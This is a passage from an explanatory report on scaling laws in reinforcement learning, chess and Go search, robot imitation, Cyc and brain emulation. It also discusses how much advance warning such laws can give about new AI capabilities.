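Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Under this law, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. For the mathematics-only model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, a doubling added about 3.9 points.

Both laws fitted very well. The reported R², the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for, was above 0.99 on average. That figure presumably refers to the averaged scores, since R² on single benchmarks ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable because the middle of an S-curve is close to a straight line.

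The straight line and the S-curve diverged when the researchers continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line, but the model that also trained on programming levelled off, so the S-curve predicted its scores better and the straight line's predictions were too high. A forecaster at step 200 had no good way to tell whether a model's scores would level off.

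Over this doubling, forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of the five benchmarks, but less reliable for programming and planning, even though one of the models had been trained on programming.

The fitted ceilings were particularly sensitive to the unit of compute. For the model trained on both subjects, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. The model had scored 36.7% at step 200, so the first fit predicted up to about 12 more points of improvement and the second only about 1. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading these ceilings as long-run limits.

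They also derived both laws from a simple theory in which RL makes a model choose successful strategies more often. The derivation explains why both laws fit the data, but it shows only that each is a good approximation over a limited stretch of training, so it gives no reason to trust either far beyond the data.

Other teams have also found regular curves. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied how mathematical performance depends jointly on model size, data and compute. The joint dependence matters because the log-sigmoid law holds for one model and one set of training problems, so a developer needs a new curve for each new model. However, Cheng and colleagues point out that both Tan's team and Khatri's tested their extrapolations only on held-out problems of the kind used in training.

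### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

None of these academic experiments shows how RL scales in the largest commercial models. Toby Ord tried to work this out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using the charts that OpenAI published when it launched its reasoning models.

On the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering, raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that the RL line was half as steep as the inference line, and that going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. The o3 chart showed a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as compute increased by a factor of 10,000.

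These readings are rough. If a hundredfold increase in compute adds 33 points, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the compute, less than half of Ord's figure.

Ord argued that scaling up RL had been good value only because it started with so little compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds about 9% to total training compute. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached that point by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from RL before scaling it further became too expensive.

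Ord estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times the pretraining compute. He assumed that 100 times the training improves a model as much as 1,000 times the inference, then squared the 1,000 because RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude. One of his two sources for the 1,000 was Jones's study of Hex, but Jones found that ten times the training was worth about 15 times the search, which makes 225 for a hundredfold increase. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000, which is still a huge increase but a twentieth of Ord's estimate. It is also doubtful that a ratio from a board game applies to language models.

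Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence was limited because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, there were few points from which to estimate a slope, and the slope might depend on details that outsiders can't see. Ord had found a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers on the axis that confirmed the hundredfold range, which weakens the first objection.

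Epoch AI's better argument was that RL methods improve. In Khatri's comparison, ScaleRL's line was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude needed, so a 10,000-fold increase in compute would become a 100-fold increase, and RL would scale as well as inference in Ord's charts. Epoch AI acknowledged that Khatri's experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the comparison shows only how much a slope can vary. It also expected that OpenAI had made RL more efficient since o3, having had little reason to do so while RL was a small part of training costs.

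Ord's slope reasonably describes two OpenAI models on one kind of test. Using it to forecast assumes that the methods stay the same, but they were changing quickly.

### Skills outside the training problems

These curves all describe a score on a chosen set of tasks, for a given model and training recipe, and don't predict what else the model will be able to do. Khatri and colleagues saw AIME scores rise with the pass rate on their own held-out problems. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while that pass rate kept improving.

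Cheng and colleagues tested this more widely. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same mathematics problems and compared their scores before and after.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
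| ToolUse | Calling other software correctly | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Both models got better at mathematics, but their scores in planning and tool use moved in opposite directions. Someone who knew the mathematics curve exactly could not have predicted whether the other scores would rise or fall. Some of the losses came more from habits than from lost skill. On one tool-use problem, Qwen made the correct call both before and after training, but after training it also generated the tool's reply itself and repeated the call, so the answer was marked wrong.

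The researchers also asked whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. They sampled 1,024 answers to each problem and counted the problems that a model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, training on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate on single attempts from 16% to 33%, but reduced the number of problems it solved at least once from 27 to 25 out of 30. This fits the idea that RL mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more often. The evidence is weak, though, because before the training Qwen had solved one of the two lost problems only three times and the other only once.

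On BoxNet, a set of 100 planning puzzles about moving boxes, the same training raised the number of puzzles Qwen solved at least once from 34 to 51, and Gemma's from 16 to 30. One puzzle requires moving three boxes to their targets, one of them by way of a neighbouring square. Gemma failed it in all 1,024 attempts before training, but succeeded in 749 after training on mathematics alone. The team chose this single puzzle as an illustration, but a forecaster who had sampled the original model on it a thousand times would have found no successes to extrapolate from. Partial credit might have given a hint, since one of the failed plans did deliver the red box.

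## Search programs, robots, hand-built systems and brain emulation

The scaling laws described so far all concern neural networks trained on text or games. People have also tried to build capable machines by searching through more chess moves, showing robots what to do, writing out common-sense knowledge by hand and copying animal brains. These approaches differ in what people scaled up, how they measured the results and whether anyone forecast a result in advance.

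### Chess programs that search without learning

A traditional chess program chooses moves by search and does no learning. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches by rules that its programmers wrote, and picks the move that leads to the best one. By one estimate from the early 1980s, each extra ply (one player's turn) multiplied the work by about 5.5, so deeper search needed much faster machines.

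Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much extra search depth improved the play of his chess machine, Belle. Belle searched eight plies when it won its first title in 1978, and in 1983 it became the first computer to earn the title of chess master, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine*. Thompson had copies of Belle play each other at different search depths. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which implies a gap of 241 Elo. The four-ply version scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version, which implies a gap of 168 Elo.

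This looks like diminishing returns, but chance could easily produce such a difference in 20 games. It would take roughly 250 games per pairing to be fairly sure. Years later, in an online exchange about a similar experiment, Henri Arsenault was unsure how many games each depth would need (Arsenault and Heinz, 1999).

Monroe Newborn, another computer-chess researcher, had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points, or about 250 for each extra ply searched. In a larger series of matches at four to nine plies, Ken Thompson found that the rule held for shallow searches but the gains shrank once ratings passed about 2,000. He later recalled estimating in the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Each extra ply took 5.5 times the work, so that meant 900 to 5,000 times as much computation as Belle used to search eight plies.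 His forecast specified an ability and the input needed to reach it, but it gave no date, and he called the calculation rough.

The team behind IBM's Deep Blue also used a rule of this kind when planning the hardware to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. They expected every tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points. Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov in 1997. A program 400 points short of its target would need 16 times the speed under Newborn's rule, but 100 times under the Deep Blue team's.

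Chess programs differ in how much they gain from faster or deeper search. Hans Berliner compared his program HiTech with LoTech, a version without most of its chess knowledge, and found that they gained different amounts from extra speed. The value of a ply also changed as programs began to skip unpromising moves. In *Computer Chess Strength*, two chess forum users, jack512 and bob, put the gain at about 50 Elo per ply for newer programs, which often need less than twice the time to search one ply deeper. Extending Belle's curve by depth would have badly overestimated the value of a ply in these programs.

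### Sixty years of chess and Go

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, whose computing power grew by a factor of about 10⁸. It fits a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of computing power, and does the same for 104 Go results since 1990.

Multiplying Elo per tenfold increase by log₁₀ 2 (0.301) gives Elo per doubling. For chess, this is 242 × 0.301 ≈ 73.

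| Estimate | Elo per tenfold increase | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn's rule for chess | 332 | 100 |
| Deep Blue team's planning figure | 200 | 60 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 | 73 |
| Go programs since 1990 | 246 | 74 |

The Deep Blue team's figure agrees well with the later fit. Both historical slopes are about half of the 510 Elo that Jones found in Hex, but Jones varied training compute, while the chess and Go figures measure computing speed, which leaves out how long a learning program trained.

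Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power and only 12% to everything else, including better algorithms. This probably overstates the effect of computing power, because newer programs had both faster machines and better algorithms, and a fitted line can't separate the two effects. Their own paper cites a study concluding that a modern chess algorithm on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue and with far less computing power.

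The line also predicts the strength of any one program only roughly. The typical error is 180 Elo in chess, equivalent to a factor of 5.5 in computing power, and 396 Elo in Go, equivalent to a factor of about 40. These lines were also fitted long after the events. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later.

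### Robots that learn from demonstrations

A robot can learn a task by imitating people. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes unusually thorough experiments with this method. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. In the main experiments, the robot had to pour water from a bottle into a mug or place a computer mouse on its mat.

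The team trained robots on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 different objects, locations, or pairs of the two, and always tested them on new ones. Testers gave up to three points for each step of a task, because recording only success or failure was too coarse to tell the robots apart. The gap between a robot's score and a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of objects or locations. The exponents were between 0.446 and 0.844, so doubling that number closes 27% to 44% of the gap.

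The law did not extend to extra demonstrations with the same objects in the same places, which soon stopped helping. In one experiment, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although the team had more than 6,400. The researchers also measured how well the network predicted the human's movements on held-out demonstrations, which is the closest equivalent to a language model's loss. This measure often didn't match how well the robot performed.

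Their one numerical forecast was that a robot would need training on 1,191 pairs of objects and locations, about 37 times their largest experiment, to score 0.99 at placing the mouse. They left others to test it. The formula has no term for unavoidable error, because six data points were too few to estimate one. If new places cause more than 1% unavoidable error, no amount of this training will reach 0.99.

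The team recommended collecting 50 demonstrations for each of 32 pairs, then tested this advice on two more tasks of similar difficulty. In new places, the robots succeeded 87.5% of the time at folding towels and 90% at unplugging chargers. Each robot still learned only one task, and the team did not study how many tasks a robot must learn before it can do an unfamiliar one.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, surveyed 327 papers to see how regularly performance scales in the rest of the field. Only 13% included a scaling study. Sartor and Thompson fitted a separate power law to each study with at least three data points, usually with the failure rate as the output.

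| Input | Papers with a scaling study | Median range within a study | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 26 | 10-fold | 0.217 | 24-fold |
| Model size | 22 | 10-fold | 0.172 | 56-fold |
| Compute | 1 | 50-fold | 0.105 | 736-fold |

The power laws fitted the data much better than straight lines did, but that is weak evidence because the power-law formula has three adjustable constants and can pass exactly through many sets of three points, while a straight line has only two constants. Sartor and Thompson also limited their analysis to exponents between 0 and 1, which excluded 13% of the studies. They said they intended the fits to describe how robots improve, not to predict performance.

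The conclusion that robots improve faster with scale than language models do is doubtful, because it compares failure rates on robot tasks with loss on text. The choice of measure can greatly change the slope.

The exponents still give some idea of how far robots have to go. The best success rate in each study averaged 67%, while homes and factories often need more than 99%. At the average exponent for demonstrations, 0.276, cutting failures from 33% to 1% would take about 300,000 times as many demonstrations, and at the median exponent about 10 million times as many. Neither figure is a serious forecast, since the typical study covered only a tenfold range, but both suggest that more demonstrations alone won't be enough.

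The survey also found 28 cases in which the smallest system never succeeded and a larger one did. According to the survey, there are probably more, because researchers tend to report the tasks on which their robots succeed. Giving partial credit for each step, as in the Tsinghua experiments, might have shown a trend in these cases.

### Cyc and the count of rules

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His earlier programs had searched for new ideas by following rules of thumb, and each had made promising discoveries but then little further progress. Lenat concluded that a program needs a lot of everyday knowledge before it can keep learning, and his staff began writing that knowledge as statements in formal logic. Lenat (1995) called machine learning and natural language understanding "free-lunch tactics" and said the project had avoided them.

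Lenat expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would start to learn for itself by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. The project grew to about 30 million statements, cost some $200 million and took 2,000 person-years of work, but Cyc did not reach that point. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat said that most of what was left to add belonged to specialist fields such as finance or oncology. At the time, a company was adapting Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for studies, and people had to add new information for that job too.

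In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus judged Cyc neither a success nor a failure, and expected it to seem more important in hindsight. Marcus may be right that future systems will need what Lenat was trying to achieve. But Lenat wrongly forecast that Cyc would learn for itself.

Cyc's costs were quite regular, at about $7 per statement. Nobody could use that to forecast Cyc's abilities, partly because the number of statements is a poor measure of knowledge. A general rule about cause and effect counts as one statement, and so does a minor fact about a politician. Cyc's language also has functions that create new terms on demand, such as one that turns any number into a calendar year, so even the number of concepts depends on how one counts. Tokens of text vary too, but a developer can draw a larger sample from the same collection, whereas Lenat's staff chose what to write next and had moved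 on to specialist subjects by 2016.

The forecast also had no intermediate values. Lenat was looking for a threshold at which Cyc would start to learn by itself, and he could not work out how far away it was from the number of statements. If success means reaching that threshold, the score is zero at a million statements and still zero at 30 million, whether or not the project is getting closer. A researcher could have looked for a curve by deleting a random half of the statements, then three-quarters, and asking each version the same questions. That would at least have shown whether adding more statements still improved the answers.

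### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in detail and building a software model that behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued in their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, that this requires little understanding of how the brain as a whole produces thought. Engineers would need only a complete description of its parts and of how each part responds to its neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this goal might be reached by extrapolating current technology, but for AI they saw no "clear metric of how far we are from success".

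They estimated that, if computing power kept growing, there would be enough by 2019 to emulate a human brain as a network of firing neurons, and enough by 2033 for a model with more of each neuron's electrical behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations on large computer clusters that approach the size of a human brain, with highly simplified neurons. So the estimate for computing power was not far off. But nobody has emulated a human brain, because nobody has the data such a model needs.

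The tools for collecting brain data have improved at measurable rates. Mapping one neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 for the first worm and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. The actual cost would probably be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated. Researchers can also record about a hundred times as much neural activity at once as they could in 2008.

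These trends don't tell a forecaster what the resulting model will be able to do. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Almost 40 years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that simulations reproduce some of its basic behaviours. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change it. Researchers have also recorded activity in only about half of the worm's neurons at once. Nobody knows which of the missing details matter, so nobody can calculate how much more data an accurate copy would need.

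In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) did look for a scaling law, though for a narrower problem. They trained networks on recordings of 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. The networks predicted the neurons' activity from what the mouse saw and did, or from the neurons' own recent activity. Predictions improved steadily with more data, but making the networks larger hardly helped beyond a moderate size. The team suggested that even larger datasets might bring abrupt new capabilities, as some people believe happened with language models, but their curves contain no evidence of this.

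Those curves show how accurately networks predict the activity of neurons, and how that accuracy relates to intelligence is unknown. A network could predict the activity of a mouse's neurons very well and still be unable to find its way through a maze. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) asks whether such networks discover the causes of brain activity or merely exploit statistical regularities.

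Company announcements are even harder to place on a curve. The startup Eon Systems claimed in 2026 to have connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body that performed several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the published code came from a brain model in a 2024 paper, and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body. Critics quoted in Türkiye Gazetesi's *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi* objected that the company was running a static wiring map through a physics program. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but that date can't be judged from a trend when the only demonstration is with one fly.

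### What a measurable law requires

| Approach | What people increased | How they measured success | Forecast before the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess search | Search depth and speed | Elo | Strength at greater depth or speed |
| Robot imitation | Objects and locations | Points for each step | 1,191 pairs for a score of 0.99, untested |
| Cyc | Hand-written statements | Whether it would learn by itself | A turning point that did not come |
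| Brain emulation | Neurons mapped or recorded, computing power | No agreed test | Enough computing power by 2019 |

The approaches with usable scaling laws all have a family of systems that differ mainly in one input. Ken Thompson could change only Belle's search depth, and the Tsinghua team trained the same kind of network on data from more or fewer places. The long history of chess programs is a weaker case, because the programs differ in much more than speed. The brains of a worm, a fly and a mouse are a weaker case still, because they evolved for different ways of life.

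Success also has to come in degrees, and weak systems need a measurable score. Elo ratings meet both conditions well, because even a poor chess program can play a slightly worse one. Cyc's turning point did not come in degrees. Brain emulation has no standard test, which Zanichelli and colleagues list among the field's main problems. They want emulations to be tested on their behaviour and their responses to controlled interference, as well as on their predictions of neural activity.

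Finding a scaling law also requires a record of the inputs, such as computing power. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from a protein structure prediction contest, which has a good graded score, but could determine the computing power used for only five systems. In robotics, only one of 327 papers studied computing power. The lack of a known scaling law in these fields is therefore weak evidence that progress is irregular, because hardly anyone has collected the data.

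The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would probably be easier to measure than an emulation, because its developers could train small and large versions of the same design, as researchers do with other learning systems.

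## How much warning remains without a known scaling law

A scaling law contains no dates, but anyone who knows how fast developers increase their training compute can turn its range into a length of time. Suppose researchers have fitted a law to runs as large as any that exist, and it stays accurate up to r times the compute of the largest one. If the largest runs grow by a factor of g each year, they are g^t times larger after t years. They reach the end of the law's range when g^t = r, so the longest warning the law can give, in years, is

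t = log r / log g

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, these are the longest warnings that forecasts could give over the ranges researchers have tested.

| What researchers forecast | Range r | Longest warning at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best scores of public models for a given compute | at most 1 | none |
| Pass rate during RL on a language model | 2 | 5 months |
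| Elo in StarPilot and Craftax, nearer test | 10 | 1.4 years |
| Elo in StarPilot and Craftax, farther test | 100 | 2.9 years |
| Maths scores of the Pythia models | about 100 | 2.9 years |
| Best model size at Chinchilla's compute | about 190 | 3.3 years |
| GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems | 1,000 | 4.3 years |
| GPT-4's loss | 10,000 | 5.7 years |

Nobody increases the compute of game-playing agents fivefold a year, so the StarPilot and Craftax rows show how much warning there would be if such agents became the leading kind of AI. Hex has no row because Jones tested his law on larger boards rather than with more compute.

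Forecasts that extrapolate further usually have larger errors. Those by Zheng and colleagues were nearly twice as far off at 100 times the compute as at 10 times. The longest warning in the table is for GPT-4's loss, which isn't a measure of any particular ability.

The length of the warning depends as much on the growth rate of compute as on the range. *on ai and compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an OpenAI analysis in which the compute of the largest AI projects doubled every 3.5 months. At that rate, nearly elevenfold a year, a range of 1,000 would give 2.9 years of warning instead of 4.3. The essay attributes the trend to companies spending more, and spending can change much faster than the price of chips.

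For a new method, g is the growth rate of the compute used in that method's own runs. If researchers have tried the method on only a few graphics cards and a large laboratory then takes it up, that compute can grow a thousandfold as soon as the laboratory has adapted its software. Even a law with a range of 1,000 might then give only weeks of warning. Byrnes expects roughly this situation.

### Why real warnings are shorter

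The formula assumes that the largest run in the fit is as large as any in existence, but researchers usually fit laws to much smaller runs. If the largest existing run used F FLOP and the largest run in the fit used C, only the part of the range above F gives any warning:

t = log(r · C / F) / log g

Suppose a scaling law can predict results for training runs up to 1,000 times larger than the ones it was fitted to. If it was fitted to runs a hundredth the size of the largest so far, it can predict only up to ten times the size of the largest. That gives 1.4 years of warning, instead of the 4.3 years it would give if fitted to runs as big as the largest.

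OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming skill from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute, but it could not have done so four years early. The small models had to share GPT-4's training methods, so OpenAI could make the forecast only once those methods were ready. The warning therefore lasted roughly as long as it took to train the large model. Only people inside OpenAI received it, because the company published the forecast and the result in the same report.

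The compute at which an ability appears is also uncertain. Suppose forecasters estimate that some ability needs 100 times the compute of today's largest run, but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the largest run's compute grows fivefold a year, the ability would arrive between 1.4 and 4.3 years from now. A government that needed two years to prepare would have to start at once, even though the central estimate is almost three years.

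### Laws that nobody has measured yet

A method can lack a known scaling law for two reasons. Its performance may follow a simple curve that nobody has measured, or it may not follow one. Outsiders can't tell which is true until somebody trains a series of systems and plots the results. Here is the number of months, for four methods, between the method's first public appearance and the publication of a well-known law for it.

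| Method | Appeared | Law published | Lag | What the method had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | 31 months | GPT-2 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Jones, April 2021 | 40 months | Superhuman chess, shogi and Go |
| PPO | July 2017 | Hilton and colleagues, January 2023 | 66 months | Beaten the world champions at Dota 2 |
| RL for reasoning (o1) | September 2024 | Khatri and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 months | Several generations of reasoning models |

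Hilton's team used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an OpenAI algorithm for training agents from rewards, and some closely related algorithms. Choosing a different method or scaling law would change these figures somewhat. Laboratories may also have known their own scaling curves long before anyone published one.

The law came before most of the abilities people now associate with the method in only one of the four cases. Even in that case the public had little warning, because OpenAI published GPT-3 four months after Kaplan's paper.

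The lag before a law is published limits the warning even if the law has a long range. Suppose the first runs of a new method use a hundredth of the compute at which a dangerous ability appears, and compute grows fivefold a year. The ability arrives after 34 months. If a law comes out after 13 months, as with o1, people have at most 21 months of warning. If it takes 31 months, as with the transformer, they have at most three. With either of the other two lags, the law comes out after the ability appears. The warning can't be longer than the time between the law's publication and the ability's arrival, or than log r / log g years, where r is the law's range and g is the factor by which compute grows each year. With fivefold growth and the range of 2 that Khatri's team tested, it would be 5 months at most, however early the law came out.

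Cost doesn't explain most of these delays. For example, finding the scaling laws for board games took very little compute. A government or foundation that wanted earlier warning could pay for scaling experiments whenever a promising method appears, if the method's developers publish enough for others to reproduce it.

### Go before AlphaGo

Computer Go is a useful historical test because a new method overtook the best humans before anyone had published a scaling law for it. Accounts differ on how much this surprised people. Hassabis, who heads AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the program won "a decade before many experts thought possible". CNA, an American research organisation, says most experts had expected it to take another 15 to 20 years.

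Brundage disputed this kind of claim in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* in March 2016, the day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. He knew of no rigorous survey of experts. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had expected to wait about a decade. But Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Around the same time, researchers at a gathering on game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Brundage's list is no more systematic than the one he criticised, but it shows that some informed people expected the result fairly soon.

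The best forecast used a simple method and was off by only one or two years. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in four years. Brundage counts the prediction as one year off, because AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie, which makes the error two years.

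Yamashita's prediction was also partly lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, judging by the highest rank that programs reached on KGS, an online Go server. If Yamashita had repeated the exercise in early 2015 with four more years of data, he would probably have predicted a later date and been less accurate.

The size of the jump depends on how it is measured. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 now, it has gained 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large.

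The study has no finished case on Go, so it gives no figure for AlphaGo. Christiano's estimate that DeepMind's best self-play system was about ten years ahead of the trend would put it at the threshold for a moderate jump. Dividing the same rise among the successive versions of AlphaGo might leave each one below that threshold. The study covered two AI trends, image recognition and chess, and found no jump of ten years or more in either.

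A threshold of ten years' progress is far too high for AI, though. Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores has been rising by 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points, more than five times the difference between GPT-4.5 and Claude Fable 5. A new system could be two or three years ahead of the trend and leave almost everyone unprepared, but it would not count as a jump in the study.

### Whether an earlier law would have helped

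Much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware. According to Brundage, the smallest version in DeepMind's tests ran on 48 processors and one graphics chip and was rated about 2,200, probably only slightly above Crazy Stone. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips and was rated well over 3,000. The extra hardware took the same method from strong amateur to professional level.

Thompson and colleagues later fitted a line to decades of Go programs, which gives some idea of what a known law could have contributed. The line rises 246 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power, so 40 times the processors would add about 390 points, and 280 times the graphics chips about 600. The real gain was over 800. The law would have accounted for a little under half of that gain on the first count and up to three-quarters on the second, which is respectable given the line's large typical error.

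But a forecaster also had to know that somebody would use so much hardware. Brundage found no other Go program running on more than 36 or so processors. At the pace of Moore's law, which *on ai and compute* puts at a doubling every 18 months to two years, going from 36 processors to the equivalent of 1,920 would take about nine to eleven years. DeepMind made that jump in one project, which made g in the formula so large that even an accurate law would have given almost no warning.

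Nobody could have found a scaling law for AlphaGo's own method much earlier, because the method was new. It combined tree search with networks trained first on human games and then by self-play. Once DeepMind had working versions, its researchers could measure the improvement from one to the next, and Hassabis could compare the current version with the one from October 2015. Outsiders got the data when DeepMind published its paper in January 2016.

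Brundage then used that data to forecast AlphaGo's strength in its match against Lee Sedol. DeepMind had tested its versions at two seconds per move. Brundage extended the relation between graphics chips and Elo to the rough equivalent of five minutes per move, about 150 times as much computation, and got a rating close to Lee's 3,500. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. The forecast was good, but DeepMind had also improved the program since the paper, so the match didn't test the effect of hardware alone. The match also took place only weeks after the paper.

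Yudkowsky, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argued that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance". Brundage thought it was unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from the trend after adjusting for hardware, data and effort. Both claims can be true, because Yudkowsky meant the trend people had tracked, while Brundage meant an adjusted trend that nobody was tracking. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's broader point that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot, whereas the obvious graph in 2014 was rank against date.

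As a remedy, Brundage proposed making regular forecasts for several levels of effort, data and hardware. A forecaster in 2014 could have asked what would happen if a rich company assigned 15 people and a thousand processors to Go. The researchers at that gathering had more or less answered this question, but nobody had put a number on the answer or estimated how likely the company was to try.

### Signals that don't need a law

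Even if a method follows no regular curve, forecasters can still track scores over time, watch for weaker versions of the ability they are worried about, and use tests of existing systems.

Outsiders can follow trends in AI performance over time without knowing anything about compute, but these trends stop holding when methods or spending change, as happened with AlphaGo.

One improvement is to plot each method separately, including those that are still behind. Grace (2020) gives an example from outside AI. In 1945, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane, at under 300 knots. In 1957, the first intercontinental missile reached about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress on the old trend. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean. Anyone who plotted rocket speeds separately could have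 seen rockets gaining on planes and worked out that the record would jump once rockets had the range.

Researchers could do the same for other methods, such as AI systems that learn without human text, while language models are still better at everything people pay for. This requires a measurable score on which the weaker method is improving. Byrnes doubts that brain-like AI would have such a score until very late.

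A weak version of an ability gives a more specific warning than an average score does. A model that occasionally finds one step of a cyberattack may soon complete the whole attack. But the weak version can be useless for a long time because some other requirement is missing. Planes got faster for 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly that far without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. An AI system might similarly have most of the skills for a long research project but fail because it loses track of its work after an hour. It would score zero on tests of the whole project until that problem was solved, while tests of each skill would show how much it could already do.

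Tests of finished systems don't depend on any trend. They are the most direct evidence of what a system can do, but they come after the ability exists, so they give no advance warning of the ability itself. They can still give warning before the system is released or stolen, or before the ability spreads to cheaper models. They miss whatever the testers don't think of trying, and a test that gives the system too little time or poor tools will underestimate what it can do.

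### Wider forecasts and earlier tests

Without a law, forecasts should cover a wider range of dates. In the earlier example, an ability was expected at 100 times the compute of today's largest run. If that estimate could now be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, and compute grows fivefold a year, the latest date moves from 4.3 years away to about 7. The low end of the range is a tenth of the compute of today's largest run, so existing hardware may already be enough once somebody trains the right system. For anyone planning safety measures, the possibility of such an early arrival matters much more than the extra years at the late end.

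Historical jumps give a rough idea of how likely surprises are. Grace reports that in the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 1.4% of new data points were large jumps that clearly departed from the earlier trend. If each new record carried that risk independently, there would be a 13% chance of at least one such jump in ten records. This probably overstates the risk for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts chose trends where it expected to find jumps. The estimate also leaves out smaller jumps that would matter in AI.

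After a surprise, forecasters should also change the rate of progress they expect. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that she looked at this only quickly. But if the pattern holds, someone who sees a new method break a trend should expect faster progress from then on, rather than a return to the old rate.

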